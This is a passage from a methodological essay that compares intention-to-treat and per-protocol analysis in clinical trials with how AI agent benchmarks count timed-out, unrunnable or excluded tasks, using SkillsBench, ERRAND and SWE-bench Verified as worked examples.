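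The trial's organisers had removed these patients after they died. Three had not been taking their medicine. The other six had not met the entry rules, for example because they had another illness or had entered the trial too long after their heart attack. Temple calls the removals "ridiculous" and says it was unclear whether the people making such decisions knew which treatment each patient had received. If they did know, they could have favoured the drug without intending to.

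The seven-day rules distorted the result much less, even though they excluded many more deaths. They were based on the idea that the drug took about a week to start working and stopped working about a week after the last dose. They excluded 33 deaths, 19 on placebo and 14 on Anturane, so the balance between the groups changed little.

Friedman and colleagues approach the same problem through the number of patients. The trial randomised 1,629 people and later declared 71 of them ineligible, 38 on Anturane and 33 on placebo. Ten of the 38 died (26.3%), compared with four of the 33 (12.1%). With all 1,629 patients in the analysis, mortality was 9.1% on Anturane and 10.9% on placebo, with a p-value of 0.20. Without the 71, mortality on Anturane fell to 8.3%, the placebo figure stayed the same, and the p-value dropped to 0.07. Removing 4% of the patients had been enough to make an unconvincing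 result look almost significant. (These totals differ from Temple's, apparently because they include deaths from all causes.)

The company had described its entry rules fairly clearly, but people still disagreed about how to apply them. An independent group later reviewed the reports of every death and classed 19 of the dead patients as ineligible instead of 14.

Temple also found problems with how the trial classified deaths. The company's most striking claim was that Anturane prevented sudden death in the first six months, with six such deaths on the drug and 24 on placebo. After Temple rechecked about half of all the deaths in the trial, the counts were 11 and 18. In one pair of cases, a patient in each group died some weeks after a second heart attack. The trial classified the placebo patient's death, 20 days after the attack, as sudden, and the Anturane patient's death, after 26 days,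 as a heart-attack death. Temple did this review alone and knew which patients were on the drug, so the new count is not reliable either. The FDA concluded only that the original classification could not be trusted.

Temple says the FDA now insists that companies fully account for every randomised patient and provide an intention-to-treat analysis, even if they prefer another method. Researchers still sometimes exclude patients after randomisation. *Colchicine in Patients With Recent Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reviews five trials of an anti-inflammatory drug. One gave patients their first dose before a procedure to open a blocked artery, then analysed only those whose procedure had succeeded. It did not report the excluded patients' characteristics, so readers cannot tell whether the exclusion mattered.

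Excluding ineligible patients is easier to defend. Lewis and Machin say that most statisticians accept it in principle, as long as the trial recorded the relevant facts before randomisation, when the treatment could not yet have influenced them. They imagine a drug known to work in moderate disease and a new trial of whether it works in severe disease. If some patients with moderate disease enter the trial by mistake, keeping them in the analysis would make the drug look better than it is in severe disease. They would like the protocol to name such exclusions in advance, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

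### The effect of assigning a treatment

An intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of assigning a treatment, which can differ substantially from the effect of taking it. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10%, but a random half of the patients assigned to it never take it. Mortality in the drug group will be 15%, so the estimated benefit will be 5 percentage points. At another hospital, where 90% of patients take the same drug, the estimated benefit will be 9 points.

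For a health service deciding which drugs doctors should prescribe, the smaller intention-to-treat estimate may be the right one, since its patients will also forget or refuse their pills. In the Coronary Drug Project, the drug niacin showed some sign of reducing deaths, but it caused hot flushes that many men could not tolerate, which limits its use to a health service.

Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, argues that intention-to-treat effects are insufficient for a patient who intends to take every dose, and that researchers should estimate per-protocol effects too. The disagreement over which analysis to use is partly about the estimand, the exact quantity that a trial is supposed to estimate.

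Dilution is more worrying when the treatment may be harmful. If half the patients stop taking a toxic drug, an intention-to-treat analysis can make its side effects look about half as common as they are among people who take it. Lewis and Machin write that nobody recommends a pure intention-to-treat approach for safety data, because it increases the risk of missing a problem.

An intention-to-treat analysis also needs an outcome for every patient in the denominator. Investigators can often find out years later from public records or relatives whether a patient died, but they cannot recover a missed measurement of how much pain a patient felt on a particular day. Lewis and Machin suggest replacing the pain scores with broader categories, such as "improved" or "worse", and counting patients who left because the treatment failed as "worse". They point out that this measures something different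 from the original score.

When possible, it is better to go back to the patients and collect the missing results. Friedman and colleagues describe a heart failure trial that compared two implanted devices with drug treatment. The devices came onto the market during the trial, and many patients in the drug group left to get one. By the end, 26% of the drug group had withdrawn, compared with 6% to 7% of the device groups. The investigators asked the patients who had left for permission to collect their results. They were able to determine survival status for 96% of the drug group, and the trial produced a usable result.

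### Adjusting for who takes the treatment

*Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (Hernán and Robins, 2017) argues for estimating the effect of following a treatment plan as well as the effect of assigning it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* (2024) defines the effect of following the plan, called the per-protocol effect, as the effect the treatment would have if everyone adhered to it perfectly. Simply dropping people who didn't adhere is usually a bad way to estimate this effect, as the placebo patients in the Coronary Drug Project show, and Hernán calls such naive analyses dangerous. The alternative is to keep data on people who stopped and use it to correct for the differences between them and those who continued.

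One way to do this is inverse-probability weighting. Suppose 100 men are taking a placebo, and half of them develop chest pain. Of the men with pain, 40% keep taking their pills and 30% die. Of the men without pain, 80% keep taking their pills and 10% die. The pills do nothing, but ten of the 60 men who continued die (16.7%), compared with ten of the 40 who stopped (25%).

To correct for this, a statistician weights each man by 1 divided by the probability that a man with the same symptoms would have done what he did.

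| Men | Number | Deaths | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, with pain | 20 | 6 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 50 | 15 |
| Continued, no pain | 40 | 4 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 50 | 5 |
| Stopped, with pain | 30 | 9 | 1/0.6 = 1.67 | 50 | 15 |
| Stopped, no pain | 10 | 1 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 50 | 5 |

After weighting, the men who continued and the men who stopped each include 50 with pain and 50 without. Twenty out of 100 die in each group, so the false benefit disappears.

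A real trial needs these weights at every visit, because patients' health and behaviour change. Ordinary statistical adjustment can fail here. If a drug prevents deaths by preventing chest pain, comparing only patients with the same amount of pain hides part of the drug's effect. But ignoring the pain is also wrong if pain causes people to stop taking the drug. Murray, a collaborator of Hernán's, recommends g-methods, a family of techniques that Robins and colleagues have developed since 1986 to deal with this problem. Inverse-probability weighting is one of them.

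In 2016, Hernán and Murray tested the approach on the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project. A placebo should not affect mortality, so a good method should find no difference between the men who took it and the men who didn't. They reduced the gap in five-year survival from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) then used more detailed records of when men died and when they stopped taking their pills. The data included 39 measurements from the start of the trial, most of them repeated at visits every four months.

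In the main analysis, the unadjusted gap was 9.6 points. Adjusting for the men's characteristics at the start reduced it to 1.5, and weighting for what happened later reduced it to 0.01. Other versions of the model gave results between −0.7 and 4.5. These results weaken the old claim that no adjustment could make the two sets of men comparable. But the 95% confidence interval around the 0.01 estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −12.2 to 13.2 points, so the data don't rule out a remaining bias nearly as large as the original gap.

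The method also depends on assumptions that a trial cannot fully check. The investigators must have measured everything important that affects both adherence and the outcome. In the example with 100 men, nobody could have calculated the weights without a record of chest pain. Each kind of patient must also include some who continued treatment and some who stopped. If every man with pain had stopped taking his pills, the trial would have no data on men with pain who continue. The statistical models must be roughly right too, and Murray and Hernán warn that a wrong assumption about how the effect of adherence builds up over time will bias the estimate. The placebo test works for deaths, but a placebo might really reduce pain, so a remaining difference in pain between people who took it and people who didn't would not prove that the method had failed.

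An intention-to-treat analysis with complete results requires none of these assumptions, so it makes sense to report that analysis first and add an adjusted per-protocol estimate where the trial collected good enough data.

### Trials that try to show a treatment is no worse

The traditional arguments for intention-to-treat analysis mostly concern superiority trials, which try to show that a new treatment is better than a placebo or an existing treatment. When patients don't take what the trial assigned them, the groups become more alike, and a real benefit is harder to find. Missing a real benefit hurts the company that makes the drug, so regulators regard the method as cautious.

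Other trials try to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than the standard one. For example, a surgeon might want to know whether a less disfiguring cancer operation saves as many lives as the usual one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) is the US guidance on these designs. RAPS's *When can non inferiority trials establish efficacy* explains that showing a new drug is not materially worse than the comparison drug is a weaker claim than showing the two are equivalent.

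*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) describes the usual test. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a margin, which is how much worse the new treatment may be. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments. If the whole interval is better than the margin, they conclude that the new treatment is non-inferior.

In such a trial, anything that makes the two groups more alike helps the new treatment pass. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and the standard drug fails in 10% of patients and the new one in 22%. With 2,000 patients in each group, all taking their assigned drug, the confidence interval for the 12-point difference would extend to about 14 points, and the new drug would fail the test, as it should. Now suppose 40% of the patients assigned to the new drug switch to the standard one, and these patients are typical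 of their group. The failure rate in the new-drug group falls to 17.2%, and the difference falls to 7.2 points. The confidence interval then extends to about 9.3 points, which is within the margin, so the inferior drug passes.

Lewis and Machin describe an extreme case in which every patient in both groups leaves the assigned treatment and receives the same standard therapy. An intention-to-treat analysis would then show no difference between the original treatments, however bad one of them was.

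For this reason, researchers have traditionally given more weight to per-protocol analyses in non-inferiority trials. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* (2014) explains that removing patients who did not adhere tends to exaggerate the difference between treatments, which makes non-inferiority harder to show. But Friedman and colleagues say that the direction of the bias from analysing only adherent patients is unknown, and *Superiority and non-inferiority* (2018) reports growing scepticism about the practice. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021) titled their systematic review of antibiotic trials *Intention-to-treat analysis may be more conservative than per protocol analysis*.

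How researchers treat missing results can also change the direction of the error. *Revisiting the Design of Phase III Clinical Trials of Antimalarial Drugs* (2008) warns against automatically counting patients who drop out as treatment failures. Doing so adds failures that may be unrelated to the drug and can make an acceptable drug look inferior. Missing or unreadable laboratory results can instead hide a real difference between drugs, so that an inferior one looks acceptable.

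Lewis and Machin advise accepting a finding of no difference only when the intention-to-treat analysis and at least one plausible per-protocol analysis both support it. This is a sensible minimum, but both analyses can support the same wrong conclusion. In the example above, 440 of the 2,000 patients on the new drug would fail treatment if nobody switched. Suppose doctors notice 220 of them getting worse and move them to the standard drug, which cures half. The intention-to-treat failure rate is then 330 out of 2,000, or 16.5%. A per-protocol analysis drops all 220 patients who switched, which leaves 220 failures out of 1,780, or 12.4%. Both rates are within the 10-point margin of the standard drug's 10%, and the per-protocol analysis makes the inferior drug look better than the intention-to-treat analysis does.

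## What a reported success rate is meant to estimate

Intention-to-treat analysis has a natural counterpart in AI evaluation, which is to keep every planned task in the denominator whatever happens when the agent tries it. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, even use the medical name for the main success rate in their study of agents that work from outdated notes. The case for bringing the rule over from medicine has four premises:

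1. Which tasks drop out can depend on how the agent did on them.
2. The tasks that drop out differ from the rest, so losing them changes the success rate.
3. Keeping every task in the denominator avoids this bias.
4. The success rate over all planned tasks is what people want to know.

If all four were true, the full-set rate would be the right headline figure for any evaluation. There is good evidence that dropping tasks can cause bias. It is less clear that counting every task in the denominator removes the bias, or that all readers of a success rate want to know the same thing.

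### Exclusions that depend on the result

The organisers of the Anturane trial removed patients who had already died. In an agent evaluation, a rule written in advance can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether agents do scientific research tasks better with "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when needed. They block most internet access and will not count the result of any run in which the agent tries to reach a blocked source. If agents mostly look for a published answer when they are stuck, this rule will remove runs that were about to fail and raise the success rate.

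Replacing lost runs can have the same effect, even when the denominator looks complete. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills, with three runs for each task and condition. Its total includes all 9,396 runs, but it used a timed-out run only when there was no completed run to replace it.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of its attempts, gets it wrong in 40% and times out in 20%. Counting timeouts as failures gives a reported success rate of about 40%, while dropping them, or replacing each with new attempts until one finishes, gives about 50%.

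Timeouts were common enough for this to matter. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed public run records from SkillsBench. In one set of records, exported before Li and colleagues made their final selection, 1,029 of 6,590 runs (15.6%) timed out and had no score. In the final selection, 78 of 9,396 runs (0.8%) had no score. The two sets cover different runs, so replacement may not explain the whole drop.

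Evaluators also have to choose which runs to count when they have more valid runs than they need. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can optimise software, uses the three most recent valid runs for each agent and task, which left out 65 others. This rule is neutral as long as nobody looks at the scores before deciding to repeat a task, but it would favour the agent if evaluators repeated tasks because the first scores were low.

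Some exclusions cannot depend on results because they come before any run. The maintainers of Inspect Evals removed a puzzle because of its licence, not because of any particular agent's score. Removing it changed which tasks the success rate describes. This kind of exclusion resembles turning a patient away from a clinical trial before randomisation.

### How much the lost runs differ

Timeouts can also be used to check the second premise, because graders sometimes score them. Zhang and Long gave a zero to the 1,013 timeouts in their analysis that had no score, because 385 of the 387 with a score had received zero. On Terminal-Bench, the same rule would be wrong for about one in eight graded timeouts.

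Of the 8,769 runs Zhang and Long analysed, 2,914 (33.2%) earned full marks. Excluding the unscored timeouts would raise the rate to 37.6%.

Buchanan and colleagues found that the weakest agents on Terminal-Bench timed out more often than they finished with a wrong answer, so dropping timeouts would raise those agents' scores by the largest proportion.

In other evaluations the lost runs are too few to matter. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which measures whether skills help with software engineering, scores timeouts as zero. Removing the nine pairs of runs that contain a timeout changes the average benefit by 0.02 points.

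### Why a complete denominator is not enough

In a randomised trial, keeping every patient in the analysis preserves the balance between groups that randomisation created. A single model's score involves no second group and no random assignment, so there is no such balance to preserve. Counting every task still stops evaluators from choosing tasks after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the success rate unbiased.

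Intention-to-treat analysis also needs an outcome for every case, and a task that the harness cannot start has no outcome. An evaluator who scores that task as zero is making an assumption about the missing result that the intention-to-treat principle does not justify.

Gao and colleagues' formula for InfraBench gives any missing run a reward of zero. With 12 tasks and three runs of each, one missing run can lower an agent's score by up to 2.8 percentage points.

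The medical reasoning applies better when an evaluation compares two conditions on the same tasks. If an agent attempts each task with and without a skill, the tasks are equally hard in both conditions. This matching partly serves the same purpose as randomisation in a trial, but dropping a task from only one condition breaks the match.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) includes a check on this kind of loss. An audit of its raw data found 40 cases where only the agent without the skill had a score and 33 where only the agent with the skill had one. Among the cases the audit could reconstruct with both scores, skills improved a combined measure of performance by 0.2153 on average. Treating the 40 cases as failures with the skill lowered the improvement to 0.1840. This was a severe test, since treating the other 33 as failures without the skill would probably have raised the figure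 again. Skills still showed a benefit, but the check gives little evidence of how well the agents would have done on the missing cases.

### Estimands and intercurrent events

Whether the full-set rate is the right quantity depends on what the reader wants to know. Medical researchers had the same problem when they argued about intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and pharmaceutical industry groups, adopted a guideline on the problem called E9(R1). Under the guideline, researchers define the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, before choosing an analysis that can estimate it.

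An estimand has five attributes, all of which have a counterpart in an agent evaluation.

| Attribute | Trial of a painkiller | Test of a hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug, its dose and any other medicines allowed | The model, the harness and the limits on time and tokens |
| Population | Adults with chronic back pain | The planned task set |
| Variable | Pain after 12 weeks | Whether the agent finds the flag in one attempt |
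| Handling of intercurrent events | What to do if a patient takes a stronger painkiller | What to do if the container runs out of memory |
| Summary | Difference in average pain between the groups | Percentage of tasks solved |

An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment starts and either changes what the outcome means or prevents it from existing. If a patient in the painkiller trial takes morphine, a low pain score no longer shows that the trial drug works. If the patient dies, there is no later pain score. The guideline separates these events from missing data. A pain score is missing if it was recorded and would have been useful, but a nurse lost the form.

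Lost agent runs divide in a similar way. If an agent fills the container's memory and crashes it, that is an intercurrent event. If an outage destroys the grader's output after the agent has finished, the score is missing data. A harness-incompatible task doesn't fit either description well, because the run never properly began. For such tasks, the evaluator has to decide whether the treatment is the model in this particular harness or the model in any harness that works.

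The guideline describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events. The *treatment policy* strategy, the closest to intention-to-treat, uses the outcome regardless of the event. Terminal-Bench does this when it grades whatever a timed-out agent has left behind. The strategy cannot be used after a patient's death or for an unrun task, because in both cases there is no later outcome to record.

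Under the *composite variable* strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. A painkiller trial could define success as low pain without morphine, so any patient who takes morphine counts as a failure. Scoring a crashed run or an unrun task as zero follows the same strategy. The full-set rate resembles an intention-to-treat result in that it includes every task, but its zeros come from a composite definition of success.

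A *hypothetical* strategy asks what would have happened without the event. In medicine this usually requires a statistical model, because a patient cannot live through the same 12 weeks again without morphine. But AI evaluators can often restore the environment, fix the fault and run the agent again.

The two remaining strategies are harder to apply. The *while on treatment* strategy uses the outcome up to the time of the event. This makes little sense for a hacking puzzle that the agent either solves or doesn't, though it could suit a long task with partial credit for each stage. The *principal stratum* strategy restricts the question to patients who would not have had the event. The tasks a harness can run are a reasonable counterpart to these patients if the evaluator can list them before testing any model. If crashes depend on what the agent does, each agent's behavior affects which tasks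 are counted, so the finished runs no longer correspond to a fixed population of tasks.

### Three answers from one set of results

Suppose an evaluator plans 60 hacking tasks. The harness runs and scores 48 of them, and the agent solves 24. Of the other 12, eight need a web browser that the harness lacks and four crash at the start because a software package is missing. The evaluator later adds the browser and the package, and the agent solves nine of those 12 tasks.

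| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do this model and this harness achieve on the whole set? | 24/60 | 40% |
| What do they achieve on the tasks the harness can run? | 24/48 | 50% |
| What would the model achieve with an adequate harness? | 33/60 | 55% |

A company considering buying the agent as it is should use the 40% figure, because the browser will be missing for its staff too. A developer comparing two versions of the agent in the original harness could reasonably use the 50% figure, as long as both versions ran on the same 48 tasks. Someone assessing whether the model could help an attacker needs the 55% figure, because an attacker can install a browser.

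The evaluator could calculate the 40% and the 50% from the original results, but needed 12 more runs to get to 55%. (Strictly, all 60 tasks should be run again in the improved harness, since a browser might also help or distract the agent on the other 48.)

An adequate harness can be hard to define. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether agents check the relevant facts before taking actions such as issuing a refund. It ran five models on the same 570 interactive cases, each in a harness associated with its own model family and in a shared one built with Inspect. Every run had a score. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 57.9% of cases in its family's harness and 53.5% in the shared one. GLM-5.2 did better in the shared harness, succeeding on 35.4% of cases compared with 28.6% in its family's harness.

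A harness can therefore run every task and still make a model look less capable than it is. The developer's harness is not always the best choice. For a test of dangerous capabilities, an adequate harness should probably be at least as good as one a competent attacker could build. Evaluators will disagree about what such a harness includes, so they need to specify which one they mean.

### When the harness causes the zero

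The main objection to the full-set rate is that a zero caused by a broken harness gives no information about the model. Dong and colleagues make this objection a rule in SkillBuffBench. They repeat or flag any run interrupted by an API timeout, a network fault, a crashed runner or a refused software licence, and such failures are "never charged to the model".

The objection is correct as a claim about the model, which doesn't become worse at hacking when a licence server denies it access. But the missing licence is a real defect in the combination of model and harness, and a customer buying that combination would want the score to reflect it.

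The objection also doesn't justify dropping the task. In the example with 60 tasks, dropping the 12 that did not run gives a success rate of 50%, the same figure the evaluator would get by keeping all 60 and crediting the agent with six successes on those 12. The agent had earned neither those six successes nor 12 failures, and it solved nine of the 12 once they could run.

If a zero is not evidence about the model, the consistent response is to run the task properly or report the result as unknown. SkillBuffBench partly does this. When infrastructure failures keep recurring for a combination of task, model and settings, Dong and colleagues will report it as "not comparable" instead of giving it a number. The suite has only four tasks so far, so losing one would remove a quarter of it.

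### How recent papers count lost runs

The 2026 papers on agents treat runs with no score in different ways, sometimes on the same benchmark. *Group of Skills* (Zeng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used the SkillsBench tasks to test a way of choosing skills for an agent. Li and colleagues scored runs with no score as zero, whereas Zeng and colleagues excluded infrastructure failures without assuming how those runs would have turned out.

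| Source | Runs lost to infrastructure or left without a score | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Repeated where possible, otherwise zero | 78 of 9,396 still had no score |
| Zeng and colleagues | Excluded | 7 to 11 of 1,566 for each method |
| Lin and colleagues | Excluded from most rates, with coverage reported | None in the main evaluation, 11 of 2,073 in a set of additional experiments |
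| *Accelerate Bench* | Repeated or continued until every place is filled | 341 API and infrastructure failures, alongside 768 scored runs |

The two SkillsBench conventions are more similar than they appear. Of the 78 runs that Li and colleagues scored as zero, 77 were timeouts of some kind. Zeng and colleagues also count timeouts as failures, so they would probably have kept nearly all of these runs and scored them as zero too. How much the conventions differ in practice depends largely on what an evaluator counts as an infrastructure failure.

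One agent can also lose a large share of its runs even when few go unscored overall. Most of the 78 unscored runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenHands harness, and they made up 9.8% of that agent's runs. With these counted as failures, the agent fully solved the task in 38.3% of its runs. If Li and colleagues had excluded them, its rate would have been 42.5%, and it would have ranked eighth instead of twelfth among the 18 combinations of model and harness.

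The same caution applies to the figures from Zeng and colleagues. Eleven runs are 0.7% of a method's total across six models, but if all 11 had come from one model, they would have been 4.2% of that model's runs with the method.

Lin and colleagues make this easier to judge by reporting coverage separately from success. They count an agent's own errors as failures, while infrastructure failures lower only coverage. In their additional experiments they scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs, so the 11 missing ones could change an overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point.

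Lin and colleagues had more trouble with another experiment, which compared how an agent judged a proposed action when it was given the evidence with how it judged the action when it had to find the evidence itself. They scored 1,786 of 1,980 runs, or 90.2%. Six of the ten combinations of model and harness had complete results, but each of the two Qwen combinations had only one complete set of matched cases out of 33. They reported the coverage for Qwen but did not estimate its accuracy. A reader who saw only the 90.2% would not know that the experiment had almost no usable comparisons for Qwen, one of the five models.

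A formula can also implicitly determine how excluded runs count. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure how efficiently agents use tools on 191 tasks. They define accuracy as the number of successes among the included runs divided by the full number of tasks, so excluding a run has the same effect on accuracy as marking it as a failure.

### What a second success rate can catch

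*ERRAND* reports an intention-to-treat rate and a conditional rate side by side. Wu and colleagues put an agent in a simulated world and gave it a briefing of 26 items, such as which paths were open and what things cost. Every item was true at the start, but the world then changed without warning. The agent could use a limited number of its actions to check whether the briefing was still correct.

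The intention-to-treat rate is the agent's success rate across all relevant steps. The conditional rate covers only the steps where the agent used something from the briefing. Before the main experiments, Wu and colleagues chose the intention-to-treat rate as their primary measure and required that, in any comparison between two methods, both rates be higher for the same method.

One of their comparisons shows why this is useful. A filter with perfect information about which items were out of date hid those items from the agent. Eager revalidation instead kept checking the most doubtful items until its budget ran out. With a budget of 12 checking actions per 100 steps, the results were as follows.

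| Method | Conditional rate | Intention-to-treat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 70.9% | 53.8% |
| Eager revalidation | 56.0% | 61.9% |

The filter looks much better on the conditional rate because the agent rarely acts on false information. But hiding an outdated item doesn't tell the agent what replaced it, so the agent does worse overall. Wu and colleagues call this problem "denominator migration", in which a method improves its success rate by reducing the number of cases on which it is judged. Requiring the conditional and overall rates to change in the same direction catches it.

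Applying the rule takes some judgement when differences are small. With a budget of 24 checking actions, Wu and colleagues' method was 5.2 points ahead of eager revalidation on the intention-to-treat rate and 0.17 points behind on the conditional rate. They treated the conditional result as a tie and limited their strongest claim, that their method was better in every respect, to the budget of 12.

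Unlike many agent evaluations, *ERRAND* used a script to record the outcome of every step, whether or not the agent used the briefing. When a harness can't run some tasks, those tasks have no recorded outcomes, so the evaluator can calculate a full-set rate only by scoring them as zero. A difference between that rate and the rate on the tasks that ran is a warning that coverage matters, but it doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth. A test of one model is even less informative, because it provides no between-method difference whose sign the evaluator could check.

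Suppose agent A solves 30 of the 40 tasks its harness can run, and agent B solves 33 of 50 in a harness that runs the whole set. A leads by 75% to 66% on the runnable-task rate, and B leads by 66% to 60% on the full-set rate. The rule would correctly stop an evaluator from declaring A the winner. But A would be the more capable agent if it could solve four of its ten missing tasks in a better harness, and the evaluator can only find out by running them.

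## When leaving tasks out changes the score and when it does not

Leaving tasks out biases a success rate only if the agent would have done better or worse on them than on the rest. Evaluators can't measure that difference, but they often know why the tasks are missing. To reason from this, statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of going missing depends on, an approach that goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

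Some of the best-documented exclusions come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. In each task, an agent receives a bug report and the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The agent edits the code, and tests hidden from it check whether the repair works. The set measures ordinary programming skill, but OpenAI also used it as one of several tests for the autonomy risks in its Preparedness Framework.

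### Three kinds of missing task

Tasks are *missing completely at random* when every task had the same chance of dropping out, regardless of what it involved or how the agent would have done on it. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI asked developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original SWE-bench. The tasks it didn't choose are missing completely at random. Tasks lost to a provider outage come close, although an outage is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one.

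Losing tasks at random makes the score noisier but does not bias it. If an agent can solve 60% of 500 tasks and 16 of them drop out at random, its score on the remaining 484 will typically be about 0.4 percentage points above or below 60%.

Tasks are *missing at random*, a confusing name, when their chance of dropping out depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as an estimate of difficulty. The developers rejected 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks as flawed, which left about 540. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a programmer more than an hour, then drew shorter tasks at random to bring the total to 500. Short tasks were therefore more likely to drop out than long ones, but which short tasks dropped out at this stage was random.

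An evaluator can correct for this second kind of loss. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives success rates for each level of estimated difficulty on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page. GPT-5 solved 69% of the 500 tasks.

| Estimated time for a programmer | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 84% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 26% | 90% |
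| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 100% |

Suppose a harness could not run a random 30 of the 42 tasks in the third row, and GPT-5 solved three of the remaining 12. Its success rate on the 470 tasks that ran would be 71.7%, which is 2.7 points too high. The evaluator could instead calculate a success rate for each row and weight it by that row's number of tasks in the full set. This gives 68.9%, which is only 0.1 points too low. But if the harness could not run any of the 45 tasks that take more than an hour, the evaluator would have no success rate for the bottom two rows. The score on the remaining tasks would be 73.2%, and no weighting could correct it.

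Tasks or runs are *missing not at random* when the chance of losing them depends on the unseen result, even among tasks that look the same in the evaluator's records. Runs that exceed a limit on output tokens, a common error on Terminal-Bench 4.0, can go missing this way. If an agent attempts the same task twice, finding the answer quickly in one run and struggling in the other, the run where it struggles is more likely to hit the limit. The task has the same difficulty label both times, so weighting by difficulty won't correct the bias.

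### What the results cannot prove

If tasks are missing completely at random, the evaluator can report the success rate on the rest. If they are missing at random, the evaluator can do the same after adjusting for whatever affected the chance of losing them. If they are missing not at random, the evaluator has to find out or assume something about the missing results.

No analysis of the completed runs can prove that one of the first two cases applies. Suppose 484 of 500 tasks have a score and the agent solved 290 of them. The recorded results would be the same whether the agent would have solved ten of the other 16 tasks, which would make the exclusions harmless, or none of them.

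A list of the excluded tasks can sometimes show that they are not missing completely at random. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) names 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI left out of GPT-5's score. Only two come from the web framework Django, which supplies 231 of the benchmark's 500 tasks by the programmer Simon Willison's count. Seven come from the plotting library matplotlib, which supplies 34 tasks, and three from pylint, which supplies ten. A random draw of 23 would include, on average, about 11 tasks from Django and one or two from matplotlib.

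So the chance of exclusion depended on the project. The 23 tasks could still be missing at random if the excluded tasks in each project, such as matplotlib, were no harder for GPT-5 than that project's other tasks. GPT-5's scores on the other 477 tasks can't show whether they were.

### Whether incompatible tasks tend to be harder

Harness problems are probably more common on harder tasks. A task that needs a network, images or several machines usually has more parts for the agent to understand and more that can break. Long runs are also more exposed to faults. A harness that crashes on average once every 100 hours will lose about 0.25% of 15-minute runs and 8% of eight-hour runs.

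An outdated software dependency, by contrast, can stop a task from running whether the bug takes five minutes or five hours to fix. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks use old versions of a project, which may no longer work with the packages installed alongside them.

A task can need network access for reasons unrelated to the skill it measures. The research institute Epoch AI blocks network access during its evaluations to stop models from looking up answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tasks then fail because their grading tests need a connection. The model may not need a connection to repair the code.

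The companies' lists of excluded tasks are also evidence against a simple link between a task's difficulty and its failure to run. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic named 11 tasks that did not work on its system. Only four are among OpenAI's 23, so the other 19 tasks on OpenAI's list apparently worked at Anthropic. If difficulty were the main reason that tasks failed to run, the lists should overlap more. Four shared tasks is still more than chance would produce, so some tasks do seem fragile wherever people run them.

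Knowing why tasks were excluded therefore helps an evaluator predict how the score will change. Missing tools and tight resource limits probably remove harder tasks in most test sets. InfraBench is a counterexample, because some of its tasks that need physical machines are among the easiest. Packaging faults probably remove a more typical mix of easy and hard tasks. An evaluator with both kinds of exclusion should count them separately.

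### The effect of Epoch AI's 16 exclusions

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks and leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its system. It ran three checks to see how much leaving them out matters.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that covers the whole set, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks. These figures are probably swapped, since 299 out of 500 is 59.8%, 290 out of 484 is 59.9%, and no whole number of solved tasks gives the figures as stated. If so, GPT-5 Mini solved nine of the 16 tasks (56%), close to its 60% on the others. Either way, leaving out the 16 tasks changes its score by about 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the effect is small for models of similar strength, but it could be larger for other models.

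Epoch AI also found that 11 of the 16 tasks had been solved at least once on an earlier version of that leaderboard. Most of the tasks are therefore solvable, but one success by any model is a low bar. The other five make up 31% of the exclusions. By comparison, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that 17% of the tasks in the full set were solved by none of the five top leaderboard entries they examined. The two figures come from different sets of runs, so they only weakly suggest that the excluded tasks are harder. The five tasks may also have gone unsolved because of the same faults that Epoch AI found.

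The third check is the largest error the exclusions could cause. If a model solved all 484 tasks and would have failed the 16 that Epoch AI excludes, its reported score of 100% would be 3.2 points too high. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller, which is reasonable for a model that fails a third of the tasks. It is less safe to expect this for the strongest models, because a few exclusions can remove most of the tasks they fail. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in Vals AI's tests, so it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. If all 15 were among the 16 excluded tasks, it would score 100% on the rest.

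### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks

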